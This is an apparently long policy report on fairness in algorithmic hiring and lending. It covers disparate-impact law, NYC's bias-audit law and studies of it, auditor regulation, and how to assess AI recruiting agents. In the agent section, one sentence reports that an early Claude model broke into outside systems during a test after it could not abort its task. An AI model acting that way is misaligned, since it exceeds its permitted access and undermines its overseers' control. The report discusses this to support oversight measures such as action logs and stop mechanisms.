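### Choosing a model with group outcomes in view

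When the employer switches models, partly because the alternative recommends more women, the number of men on the list falls by 14. Critics call this discrimination too. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, makes this argument about race in a lawsuit against New Jersey's disparate-impact rule. It argues that the surest way for lenders to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

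The critics' best authority is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful without a strong basis in evidence for thinking the exam would have made the city liable.

But those firefighters had already studied for the exam and passed it. The same opinion allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Neither model in the example takes an applicant's sex as an input, each applies one rule to everyone, and no applicant has a right to the older model.

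That reply is strongest when the new model drops a criterion that has little to do with the job, because the change would make sense even if there were no gap. It is weaker when a vendor tries 500 versions and keeps the one with the ratio it wanted. The present Justice Department might reject it in both cases. An employer can reduce the risk by recording a job-related reason for each change and choosing the model before scoring any live applicants. If the employer wants to help women who were rejected because of the old penalty, inviting extra people to interview is safer than withdrawing interviews from men who already have them.

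### How lenders do it

American lenders have been making these choices for decades, and Black and colleagues give the first detailed account of how they do it. They approached more than 100 people and interviewed 35, from dozens of organisations. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending unit. These units typically rate each model by how directly it affects customers. Many also sort the model's inputs into red (banned), yellow (needs analysis) and green (clearly related to credit). Models that approve or price loans get the most thorough tests for disparate impact.

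When a test shows a gap, most of these lenders use *drop-one* analysis, removing one input at a time and retraining the model. Several participants thought this no longer worked for complex models, probably because the remaining inputs contain much the same information as the one removed. A few lenders train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the best.

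Many lenders deal with the legal objection by keeping race and sex data away from the people who build the models and having a separate team run the tests. At one firm, the builders couldn't see the results, so the testers told them to change a model without telling them what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its builders a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic data. Some firms now let one team build the best model it can, stop, and then test it for disparities. This is more practical, and it is still clear when group data enter the process.

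The fair-lending team only advises, so executives can reject an alternative model and accept the legal risk. Many tolerate almost no loss of performance. One participant described modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful. Another pointed out that the same lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. That is a good argument for using the same tolerance when choosing a model and when deciding whether to retrain it. An employer that would ignore a one-point drop in accuracy over the summer can't easily call the same drop unacceptable in an alternative with a ratio of 0.88.

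Some of the work is mostly for show. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests for ordinary credit models because it was confident it could justify the models as common practice. Another lender considered a model low-risk if the default rates it predicted for each group were no worse than past rates, but that comparison doesn't show whether a fairer model exists.

According to the participants, supervision has kept these programmes going. Bank examiners visit regularly, whether or not anyone has complained, and ask to see the tests and the search for alternatives. Participants said this worried them more than private lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

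Employers have nothing comparable. The EEOC depends almost entirely on complaints, and a rejected applicant rarely knows enough to file one. Employers also have worse data than lenders, because they rely on a supervisor's opinion, while a lender learns whether each borrower repaid. The study left out small lenders and state regulators, and its participants may have made their work sound better than it was. They spoke before the federal government changed its position.

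### The federal retreat

Supervision depends on regulators wanting to do it. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule removing disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which took effect on 21 July. The CFPB had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

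Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* points out that lenders can still face disparate-impact claims despite the rule, under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under state law. A lender that uses a neutral criterion as a proxy for race still commits intentional discrimination. For car loans and credit cards, the question is whether the credit statute itself covers disparate impact. Its text has no explicit "effects test", and the Supreme Court has never decided the point. Black and colleagues write, however, that courts have consistently held that the statute covers disparate impact.

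Courts may soon have to decide whether the CFPB's rule stands. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn it on 29 October 2026, according to an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit.

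The statute is much clearer in employment because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Rejected applicants can therefore sue even if the EEOC won't.

### New Jersey and Massachusetts

New Jersey has moved in the opposite direction with a rule, in force since 15 December 2025, that covers employment, housing, home loans, public accommodations and contracting. An employer in a disparate-impact case must show that its practice is job-related, and the applicant must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In housing and home loans, the landlord or lender must prove that no such alternative exists.

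Read strictly, that requirement would demand the proof that no search can supply. The rule relaxes it by letting the landlord or lender show which options it considered, and how and why it chose one. A dated record of 400 candidate models, with the tolerance set in advance, is close to what the rule describes.

Under the rule, employers don't have to test hiring software, but a tool may have a disparate impact if the employer hasn't adequately tested it before use and shown that it doesn't harm a protected group. If an employer's practice causes a disparate impact through a vendor's product, the employer must have taken reasonable steps to ensure that the product complies. People can challenge a policy once the organisation has approved or announced it, even before it takes effect, but not while staff are still debating it. Testing a screener therefore carries the least legal risk before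 anyone approves it. New Jersey also adopted the 1978 Uniform Guidelines and applies them to every characteristic its law protects, including age and disability, so the four-fifths rule will probably still apply there even if the EEOC withdraws it.

The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on 3 September 2026, objecting that someone could challenge a lender using census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. This objection has some force, because the rule allows census data as evidence where the facts make them relevant, and its general provisions set no minimum gap. The association also objects that an interest in diversity can justify a practice on its own, which overstates the rule. Diversity *may* count as a legitimate interest, but a lender would still have to show that the practice was necessary to achieve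 it and that no less discriminatory alternative would do. No judge had ruled when Romero reported the case.

Massachusetts has used its existing consumer-protection and lending laws against the student lender Earnest Operations, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest also automatically rejected some people because of their immigration status.

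The case ended in a settlement, so it sets no precedent on how much testing is enough, but the remedies are still instructive. Earnest agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, write policies for its use of AI, and report regularly to the attorney general. The college default rate is a good candidate for drop-one analysis because it penalizes applicants for what other students did. Regular reports also give the state a limited form of the supervision that banks face and most other companies don't.

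### Watching the system in use

A new model can go wrong after a successful test, so the employer should decide in advance what will reopen the assessment. California allows up to 45 days to update an assessment after a material change, but a faulty screener can reject thousands of people in that time.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates the screener | Score saved résumés with both versions and compare the group ratios |
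| The employer uses it for a new job or moves the cut-off | The evidence of job-relatedness and the ratios for that use |
| The applicants change, for example after a new advertising campaign | The ratios for each source of applicants, and the accuracy check |
| A new recruiter starts, or recruiters get new instructions | The test of how scores affect their decisions |
| Several complaints describe the same problem | A test of that problem |
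| The vendor or a researcher finds a fairer method | The search for alternatives |

Detecting gradual changes requires numerical alarms. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each month, and the recruiter opens the top 100 résumés. If the true ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.88, about 47 of those résumés will be from women. If an alarm went off whenever the monthly ratio fell below 0.80, it would give a false alarm about three months in ten, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

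Two alarms, one monthly and one yearly, work better. The monthly alarm could sound when 36 or fewer of the top 100 are women, which would happen by chance less than one month in fifty. If a bad update cut the true ratio to 0.50, this alarm would have about a 75% chance of catching it in the first month, but it would usually miss a slide back to 0.76. To catch that slide, the employer can pool the year's 1,200 selections and investigate if the ratio is below 0.80. This check would catch it about four times in five, with a false alarm about one year in twenty.

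The employer should monitor accuracy as well, since a screener that no longer identifies suitable applicants could still have a perfect ratio. If managers normally judge 79 of the top 100 suitable, a month with 70 or fewer would be unusual enough to investigate. The employer also needs to track the share of applicants who don't state their sex, because the ratio becomes less reliable as that share grows.

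Each alarm needs a named person who can act on it and a deadline, perhaps two working days. That person might restore the screener's previous version, or stop using it to reject people while an analyst looks for the cause. Reading all 2,000 résumés would take about 67 hours, so the employer should arrange for extra recruiters in advance. If it abandons the screener, it should measure the recruiters' selection rates too, since their choices may produce a worse ratio than the software did.

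## Who checks the assessment

The employer's complete file on its résumé screener would include the impact ratios, the tests and the reasons for dropping the gap penalty. The employer could keep the file to itself, give it to a regulator on request, publish a summary, or pay an outsider to test the screener. This choice affects who checks the assessment, and different readers will catch different mistakes.

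| Arrangement | Where it exists | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal file | Most of California's risk assessments, most of the time | Faults that staff can see and want to fix | Claims that suit everyone who signs the file |
| File for a regulator on request | California, Colorado's and Connecticut's privacy acts | Missing sections, late updates, claims with no test behind them | Anything in a file the regulator never requests |
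| Published summary | New York City, Canada's federal government | Bad arithmetic, copied results, patterns across organisations | Whatever the summary omits, and organisations that publish nothing |
| Independent audit | New York City | Hand-picked data and wrong calculations, if the auditor gets the records | Questions the client didn't ask |

Internal review lets staff fix a fault before the screener rejects anyone. Verma and colleagues warn that when an outside audit comes after launch, some harm may spread before anyone repairs the fault.

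The threat of a regulator's request leads businesses to write better assessments only if a request is reasonably likely. If an agency oversees 5,000 businesses and requests assessments from 50 of them each year, each business has a 1% annual chance of being asked. California's regular filing requirement helps a little, because the agency will know which businesses say they did assessments and can ask a large employer why it filed nothing.

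Published summaries let outsiders compare organisations. For example, a reader may notice identical figures in two employers' summaries, which neither employer's staff would see. An auditor can also examine the records behind the figures. But if the audit stays private, other auditors learn nothing from it, and Holstege and colleagues say this holds back public knowledge of auditing standards.

### New York City's rules

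Local Law 144 combines an independent audit with a published summary. The city delayed it twice, and it took effect on 5 July 2023.

The law covers tools based on machine learning or similar techniques that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city's rule defines this phrase narrowly, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, add that the computer must have set at least some of the weights. The law would not cover a screener made up entirely of hand-written rules, even if they were written to discriminate.

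An employer whose recruiter opens only the top 100 résumés is covered, because it rejects the other 1,900 people on the score alone. A second employer that buys the same screener wouldn't need an audit if its recruiter reads every résumé and treats the score as one factor among several. Both employers would be complying, but someone who applied to both would find an audit only on the first employer's website.

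Covered employers must also tell candidates about the tool and how to request an alternative process. They don't have to grant the request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it.

The auditor must be independent of the employer and the vendor, but one of them chooses and pays the auditor. The vendor usually holds the data but has no duties under the law.

Fines apply for each day of a violation, so a year-long violation would cost at most $547,500. But the law doesn't make clear whether to count violations by system, applicant or job advertisement.

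### The search for audits at 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents produced under the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if applying for work, with up to half an hour for each employer. The researchers checked what the students found, then emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

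The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

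The study doesn't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the number of employers the law covered is unknown. If only 20 of the 267 employers with city jobs were covered, 14 audits would mean that 70% complied. If 200 were covered, the figure would be 7%. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding an audit. Only the last two look like violations, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies.

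Much depends on employers' own judgement of whether the law applies to them. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said it didn't. In a separate case, one employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool. Candidates have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is outside the law.

Wright and colleagues would base coverage on what the tool does, so any system that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however the employer says it uses the output. That would remove most of the ambiguity, although it would also cover employers whose recruiters read every application. A less burdensome fix would be to require anyone who buys such a tool to file a one-page statement of why it isn't covered, which would give the city a list to check.

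### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from 31 employers and vendors. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit.

In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. This may be consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.80, because one audit can contain 20 ratios or more. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.80, independently of the others, more than a third of audits with 20 ratios would include at least one that did. The two studies also covered different reports.

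Neither figure shows how fair hiring tools are in general, because employers may publish only the good results. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below four-fifths (0.80), and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.80. If the other 60 all publish but only five of the 40 do, a reader will find 65 audits, about 8% of them below 0.80, when the true share is 40%.

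Employers have a reason to behave this way, because a lawsuit that relied on a bad ratio could cost far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.80 in two categories. The company didn't reply when the researchers asked why, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

The published ratios also rested on incomplete data. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and some audits were missing it for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each ratio as if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group and had failed. On that assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The assumption is extreme, as they acknowledge. When these applicants were instead spread across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share fell to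 28%.

About one report in six used test data instead of real applicants' records. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which will produce ratios near 1 for large groups regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

Some figures also appear in more than one company's report. Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seem to draw on the same analyses. This may well be lawful, since the city lets employers pool data, but readers often can't tell how many of the applicants, if any, applied to the company that posted the audit.

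Comparing audits from one year to the next is hard for similar reasons. Of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13. Some employers or auditors had erased the earlier audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits with the enforcing agency in a standard format and that the agency keep every version public. This wouldn't make anyone disclose a hidden audit, but people would no longer have to hunt for the ones that are disclosed.

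### What auditors say about their own work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. The interviewees didn't agree on what an auditor is. Some only calculated ratios and wrote the report. Others prepared clients for the audit, advised them on fixing problems, or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. Many had worked for the client before.

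It is hard for an auditor to advise a client and also stay independent of it. One interviewee needed to work closely with clients to get data good enough to audit. Two others pointed out that US law bars a company's financial auditor from selling it certain other services, because the auditor might be lenient with a client it wants to keep. Both concerns are reasonable, and one way to address them is to have one firm prepare the data and another test it. Some employers did early audits in-house, reasoning that a different department was independent, but the city's rule excludes anyone who works for the employer.

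Applying the formula takes an auditor little work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm built to automate the city's required tests. Choosing the data requires judgement, and the city gives little guidance on it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the national figure. If the sex labels are unrelated to the actual applicants, the calculated rates for men and women will be nearly equal, even if the tool rejects every woman.

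Clients' attitudes also made auditing harder. Some said they couldn't be biased because they didn't collect data on sex or ethnicity. Vendors resisted releasing records, and non-disclosure agreements were a further obstacle. Some clients were "frugal" with their data and gave full access only after the first results showed a problem. This is risky because the auditor learns least about the clients whose first sample happens to look clean.

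### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective", as DLA Piper reports.

The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so their firm has an interest in how strictly the city reads audits.

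Nobody has ruled on the 17 potential violations. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published something, so neither check could find employers that had published nothing, including any that had hidden a bad result.

The department mostly waits for complaints, and the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 line. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to send the complaint to the employer it was about.

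The department responded that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That may be true, but an agency that relies on complaints and loses most of them wouldn't have such evidence. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor yearly renewals, consult the city's technology office and, where useful, ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

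Sources disagree about whether the department could do more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely uses it. The department can at least read employers' websites, as 155 students did. Finding out how much weight a recruiter gives to a score would be harder without the power to demand records.

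Little has changed since. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described the law as in effect and cited the enforcement gaps. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but doesn't alter the 2021 duties. The city has a similar problem with the AI its agencies use. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare their own tools.

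### What the law achieved

Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who has written a book on hiring software, called the law "absolutely toothless" in an article by SHRM, the human-resources association. The law's defenders claim less for it than its sponsors did. An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues said, "I call this the first pancake", meaning that the first one always comes out badly and the later ones are better for it.

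Several auditors described changes at client companies. One said the audit had made companies write a single document about each system, which gave staff a shared vocabulary for discussing AI. Others used the audit to sell training or help with data management, which was more profitable than the audit. These auditors were describing the value of their own services, so their accounts deserve some skepticism. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits.

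Wright and colleagues are a little less critical of the law. They think it is most likely to work by forcing employers to stop, measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One company told them that it had stopped using automated tools for its New York City jobs. That is a real change, but nobody knows whether applicants benefited. The recruiters who replaced the software may be more biased, and no law requires the company to publish the recruiters' impact ratio.

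The law's publication duty also made it possible to criticize the law. Without that duty, Gerchick and colleagues would have had no audits to examine, and nobody would know about the random scores.

### Europe and Canada

Europe and Canada have required impact assessments for longer than US states have. Under the European Union's data protection law, an organisation must do a *data protection impact assessment* before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. If the risk stays high despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts processing. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, so most of the evidence about these assessments comes from individual cases.

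In one of the clearest successes, a 2018 assessment for the Dutch justice ministry found eight high privacy risks in the government's version of Microsoft Office, which was sending Microsoft data on how people used the software. The government negotiated changes, and a follow-up assessment in 2019 found that those risks were gone from the desktop version. The assessment clearly mattered, but so did the government's size as a customer, with about 300,000 workstations. An employer with $60 million in revenue can't expect the same attention from its résumé-screening vendor.

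South Wales Police had an assessment when it began scanning crowds with facial recognition. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the assessment was deficient because it had not properly dealt with the effect on people's privacy rights. The court also held that the force had never done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force later had the National Physical Laboratory test the system. It took a lawsuit to bring about the scrutiny the assessment should have provided, although the written assessment gave the court something specific to criticize.

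In Canada, federal departments must publish the questionnaire described earlier before they launch a system. In 2024 a research group led by Joanna Redden of Western University listed 303 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tried, while the government's public register held about 18 assessments. The duty covers only tools that help make administrative decisions and doesn't apply to older ones, so, as in New York City, the difference doesn't establish about 285 violations. But some of the gap looks like avoidance. In 2021 the *Globe and Mail* reported that the defence department had used two companies' AI tools in a hiring campaign without completing the assessment.

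The register also leaves out the assessments that worked best. A department that fills in the questionnaire, dislikes the answers and drops the project never publishes its assessment, because it has nothing to launch. In New York City the missing documents probably make the tools look fairer than they are, while in Canada they may make the assessments look less useful. Regulators could fix this by asking departments to report abandoned projects and explain in a sentence why they dropped them.

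These cases show that an assessment can change a decision, but not how often that happens. Estimating how often would require something like a comparison of similar projects with and without the assessment duty.

### Compliance as a symbol

In the early 1990s, the sociologist Lauren Edelman began developing a theory that would predict much of New York City's experience. American discrimination law told employers not to discriminate but said little about how to comply. Employers set up things that looked like compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and lawyers and personnel managers spread these from company to company as good practice. Judges then began to accept their existence as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had thus helped to write the standard by which courts judged them. In 2011 Edelman and colleagues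 published a study of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, which found that judges had increasingly deferred to such structures.

Some of the evidence from New York City fits the theory well. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor's claim that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a client, although clients that failed might not have published their audits.

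The theory's critics have some good evidence. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that the share of women and Black people in management tended to rise after a company made a person or committee responsible for diversity. Diversity training did much less. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in five countries for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They found that officers in the United States and Germany, where rules were vague but regulators were active, had more influence than their counterparts elsewhere, who had detailed paperwork duties.

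The theory itself also has a problem, because almost any policy can look symbolic from the outside. When a bias audit finds nothing, the audit may be for show or the tool may be fine. The planted-fault check described earlier is one way to tell. Another is to look for a case in which the company lost something because of a bad result.

Black and colleagues place their interviews with lenders among studies of firms that substitute "performative compliance practices" for real change, but the bank examiners described earlier helped to keep the lenders' programmes from becoming merely symbolic. Edelman's theory explains how companies respond to a vague duty when nobody checks their compliance closely. A state that wants more than symbolic compliance needs to pay for someone to review the assessments closely.

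### New rules for auditors

Three state laws passed in 2026 try to improve the people who do the looking. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from an advocacy group that testified for the California bills, describes them:

- California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and forbids anyone who isn't on it to offer or conduct an AI audit.
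- California's SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies that check whether an AI developer follows the law and its own safety rules.
- Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission to study how the state should license such organisations and to recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

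These laws address the supply of auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. That duty has to come from elsewhere, such as Illinois's new requirement for frontier developers.

With a registry, employers and regulators could at least see who does audits. But who has to register depends on what counts as an audit. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed already refuse to be called auditors and say they do assessments or help clients prepare. If California regulates only work called an audit, more firms may call their work something else. If it defines audits broadly, a university group that tests a screener for free might have to register before helping a rejected applicant.

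SB 813 addresses the lack of standards. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that New York City left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes borrowing from financial auditing, where the auditor checks a company's claims against criteria fixed in advance. Two auditors should then reach the same answer on the same screener. For hiring software, the criteria might require a sample that the auditor draws, the ratio at the cut-off actually used, and a limit on missing data.

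Who attends the working groups will matter. Groves and colleagues counted 46 public comments on the last draft of New York City's rule. Vendors, hiring platforms, employment lawyers, audit firms and civil-society groups all commented, but labour organisations were poorly represented. Civil-society commenters asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", but the city kept them, as industry commenters had asked.

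Requiring auditors to register and follow a common standard does not change who pays them. Arthur Andersen was a licensed firm applying detailed accounting standards when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

An experiment in India shows how much payment matters. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors tended to report figures just under the legal limit, whatever the true level. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a different system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report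 falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

The same system could work for hiring software. Each vendor would pay into a state fund according to its number of customers, the state would pick an auditor from the registry, and a second auditor would repeat one audit in ten. The repeat audits are probably essential, because an auditor paid a fixed fee would otherwise have an incentive to do as little work as possible. Repeating an audit of a screener that the vendor updates every month is harder than remeasuring a factory's emissions, so the vendor would have to keep the audited version available.

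Liability is the remaining gap. Under Local Law 144, the city fines the employer, even if the auditor made the mistake. In California, *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) generally limits an accountant's duty of care to the client, although others may have a claim if the accountant meant them to rely on a statement that turns out to be false. If courts treat AI auditors the same way, a rejected applicant will struggle to sue the firm that approved the screening tool. The employer could sue, but it has little reason to challenge a favorable report until someone else proves it wrong.

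If auditors were liable to every applicant, a firm that faced 2,000 claims after each hiring round might leave the market or fill its reports with disclaimers. Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 audit firms, and three of them had produced more than half of the reports. A narrower rule could make the auditor liable only for failing to follow the published standard or for hiding a known conflict of interest. The state could also suspend a firm whose results repeatedly fail the second check. Virginia's commission hasn't yet recommended a bill, so it could propose all of this from the start.

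## Assessing AI agents

A résumé screener reads a résumé and returns a score. Suppose an employer replaces it with an *AI agent*, a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as email, browsers or databases. For each call-centre vacancy, the agent searches a commercial database of 40,000 profiles and writes to 600 people. About 200 agree to a 20-minute telephone interview, which the agent conducts. It then ranks them all, and a recruiter meets the top 20.

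Much of the screener's assessment still applies to the agent, but it has nowhere to list some of the worst mistakes the agent could make, which don't involve a score. For example, the agent could email a candidate's current boss to check a date, or promise a wage that the employer doesn't pay.

### What carries over

| Field | Status | What the agent's file needs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Still works | A measurable aim, such as filling a vacancy in 20 days instead of 35 |
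| Group outcomes | Still works | An impact ratio for each stage: message, interview, shortlist |
| People affected | Rewrite | People who never applied, plus referees and current employers |
| Inputs | Rewrite | Everything the agent can open, including web pages and text that strangers wrote |
| Outputs | Rewrite | Messages, bookings, questions and payments as well as scores |
| Human review | Rewrite | Which actions need approval beforehand, and from whom |
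| Version | Rewrite | The model, instructions, tools and settings, because each can change separately |
| Permissions and tools | Missing | What the agent may do, and what enforces each limit |
| Action log | Missing | A record of every step, not just the final ranking |
| Spending limits | Missing | A cap for each vacancy and each day |
| Power to stop | Missing | A named person, a tested off switch and a way for the agent to give up |

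*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) usefully divides an agent's permissions into four parts: the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. The employer might let the agent read profiles but not payroll, infer customer-service experience but not pregnancy, and use email to invite people but not to reject them. Tools and actions need separate entries because an email account that lets the agent send an invitation usually also lets it read the inbox and delete messages.

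The file should also explain how the employer enforces each limit. A $500 spending limit in the agent's instructions works only if the agent follows them, while a $500 limit on the payment card works even if it doesn't.

An assessment of an AI agent needs a log of the agent's actions. If a recruiting agent contacts people and 400 of them never get an interview, a list of final scores can't show why. For each action, the log needs to record the time, the tool used, what the agent sent and received, the person affected, the cost and any human approval. The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 act doesn't include an action log in its examples of records to keep.

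Somebody on duty must be able to stop the agent and any messages waiting to go out immediately, and should have practised doing so. The agent also needs a way to abort its task. In one incident that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test after it couldn't abort its task. The recruiting agent could have a command that hands the vacancy back to the recruiter with a note.

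### Which of its acts the laws cover

California's privacy regulations don't mention agents, and the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) declined a request to restore AI to the definition of automated decisionmaking technology. CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* explains that the existing definition already covers technology that uses AI, so the same human-involvement test applies to an AI agent as to a screening tool. Colorado's definition of a consequential decision is wider because it includes an "action" that relates to someone's selection for a job.

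| What the agent does | Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | California's ADMT rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses 600 people from 40,000 profiles | Unclear, because the act exempts "search" | Unclear, because nobody has applied yet |
| Writes to them | Probably exempt as marketing | Probably exempt as advertising |
| Schedules the calls | Exempt unless it affects who gets the job | Covered only if it ends someone's chances without human involvement |
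| Conducts the interviews | Covered if its questions or notes affect the ranking | Depends on whether a person reviews the interviews |
| Ranks 200 people | Covered | Probably covered for the 180 whom nobody reviews |
| Emails a candidate's boss by mistake | Not covered | Not covered |

The search exemption is the hardest to apply. The agent passes over 39,400 people at this step, far more than in the final ranking. If "search" means only what an ordinary search engine does, choosing 600 people is selection and the act covers it. If it means any search of a database, the largest cut in the process is exempt. The narrower reading fits the act better, because the act treats ranking and constraining as ways to influence a decision. But under that reading, the employer might have to send rejection notices to thousands of people who had never heard of the job. It would help if the attorney general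 settled this by rule.

A routine task such as scheduling can become a decision. The act exempts "routine scheduling" only when the scheduling doesn't materially influence selection. If an agent offers calls only between nine and five and drops anyone who can't take one, it screens out people with day jobs.

Human involvement is also harder to achieve in California with an agent. A recruiter reviewing the 180 people below the shortlist would need more than the agent's summaries, because those need checking too, and the recordings alone last 60 hours. In Colorado, according to the law firm ZwillGen, an employer might argue that a system doesn't materially influence the outcome if a reviewer examines every output with its inputs and judges independently. That argument is easier to make for a screener that produces 2,000 scores than for an agent whose outputs include every search and follow-up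 question.

Other California duties cover some of the gaps. Morgan Lewis (2025) lists automated inferences about job seekers as a trigger for a risk assessment, so the interviews may require one even if a recruiter makes every decision. The state's employment discrimination rules also apply, and their examples include directing recruiting material at targeted groups. An agent that mostly writes to young men could therefore cause a problem under those rules before anyone applies.

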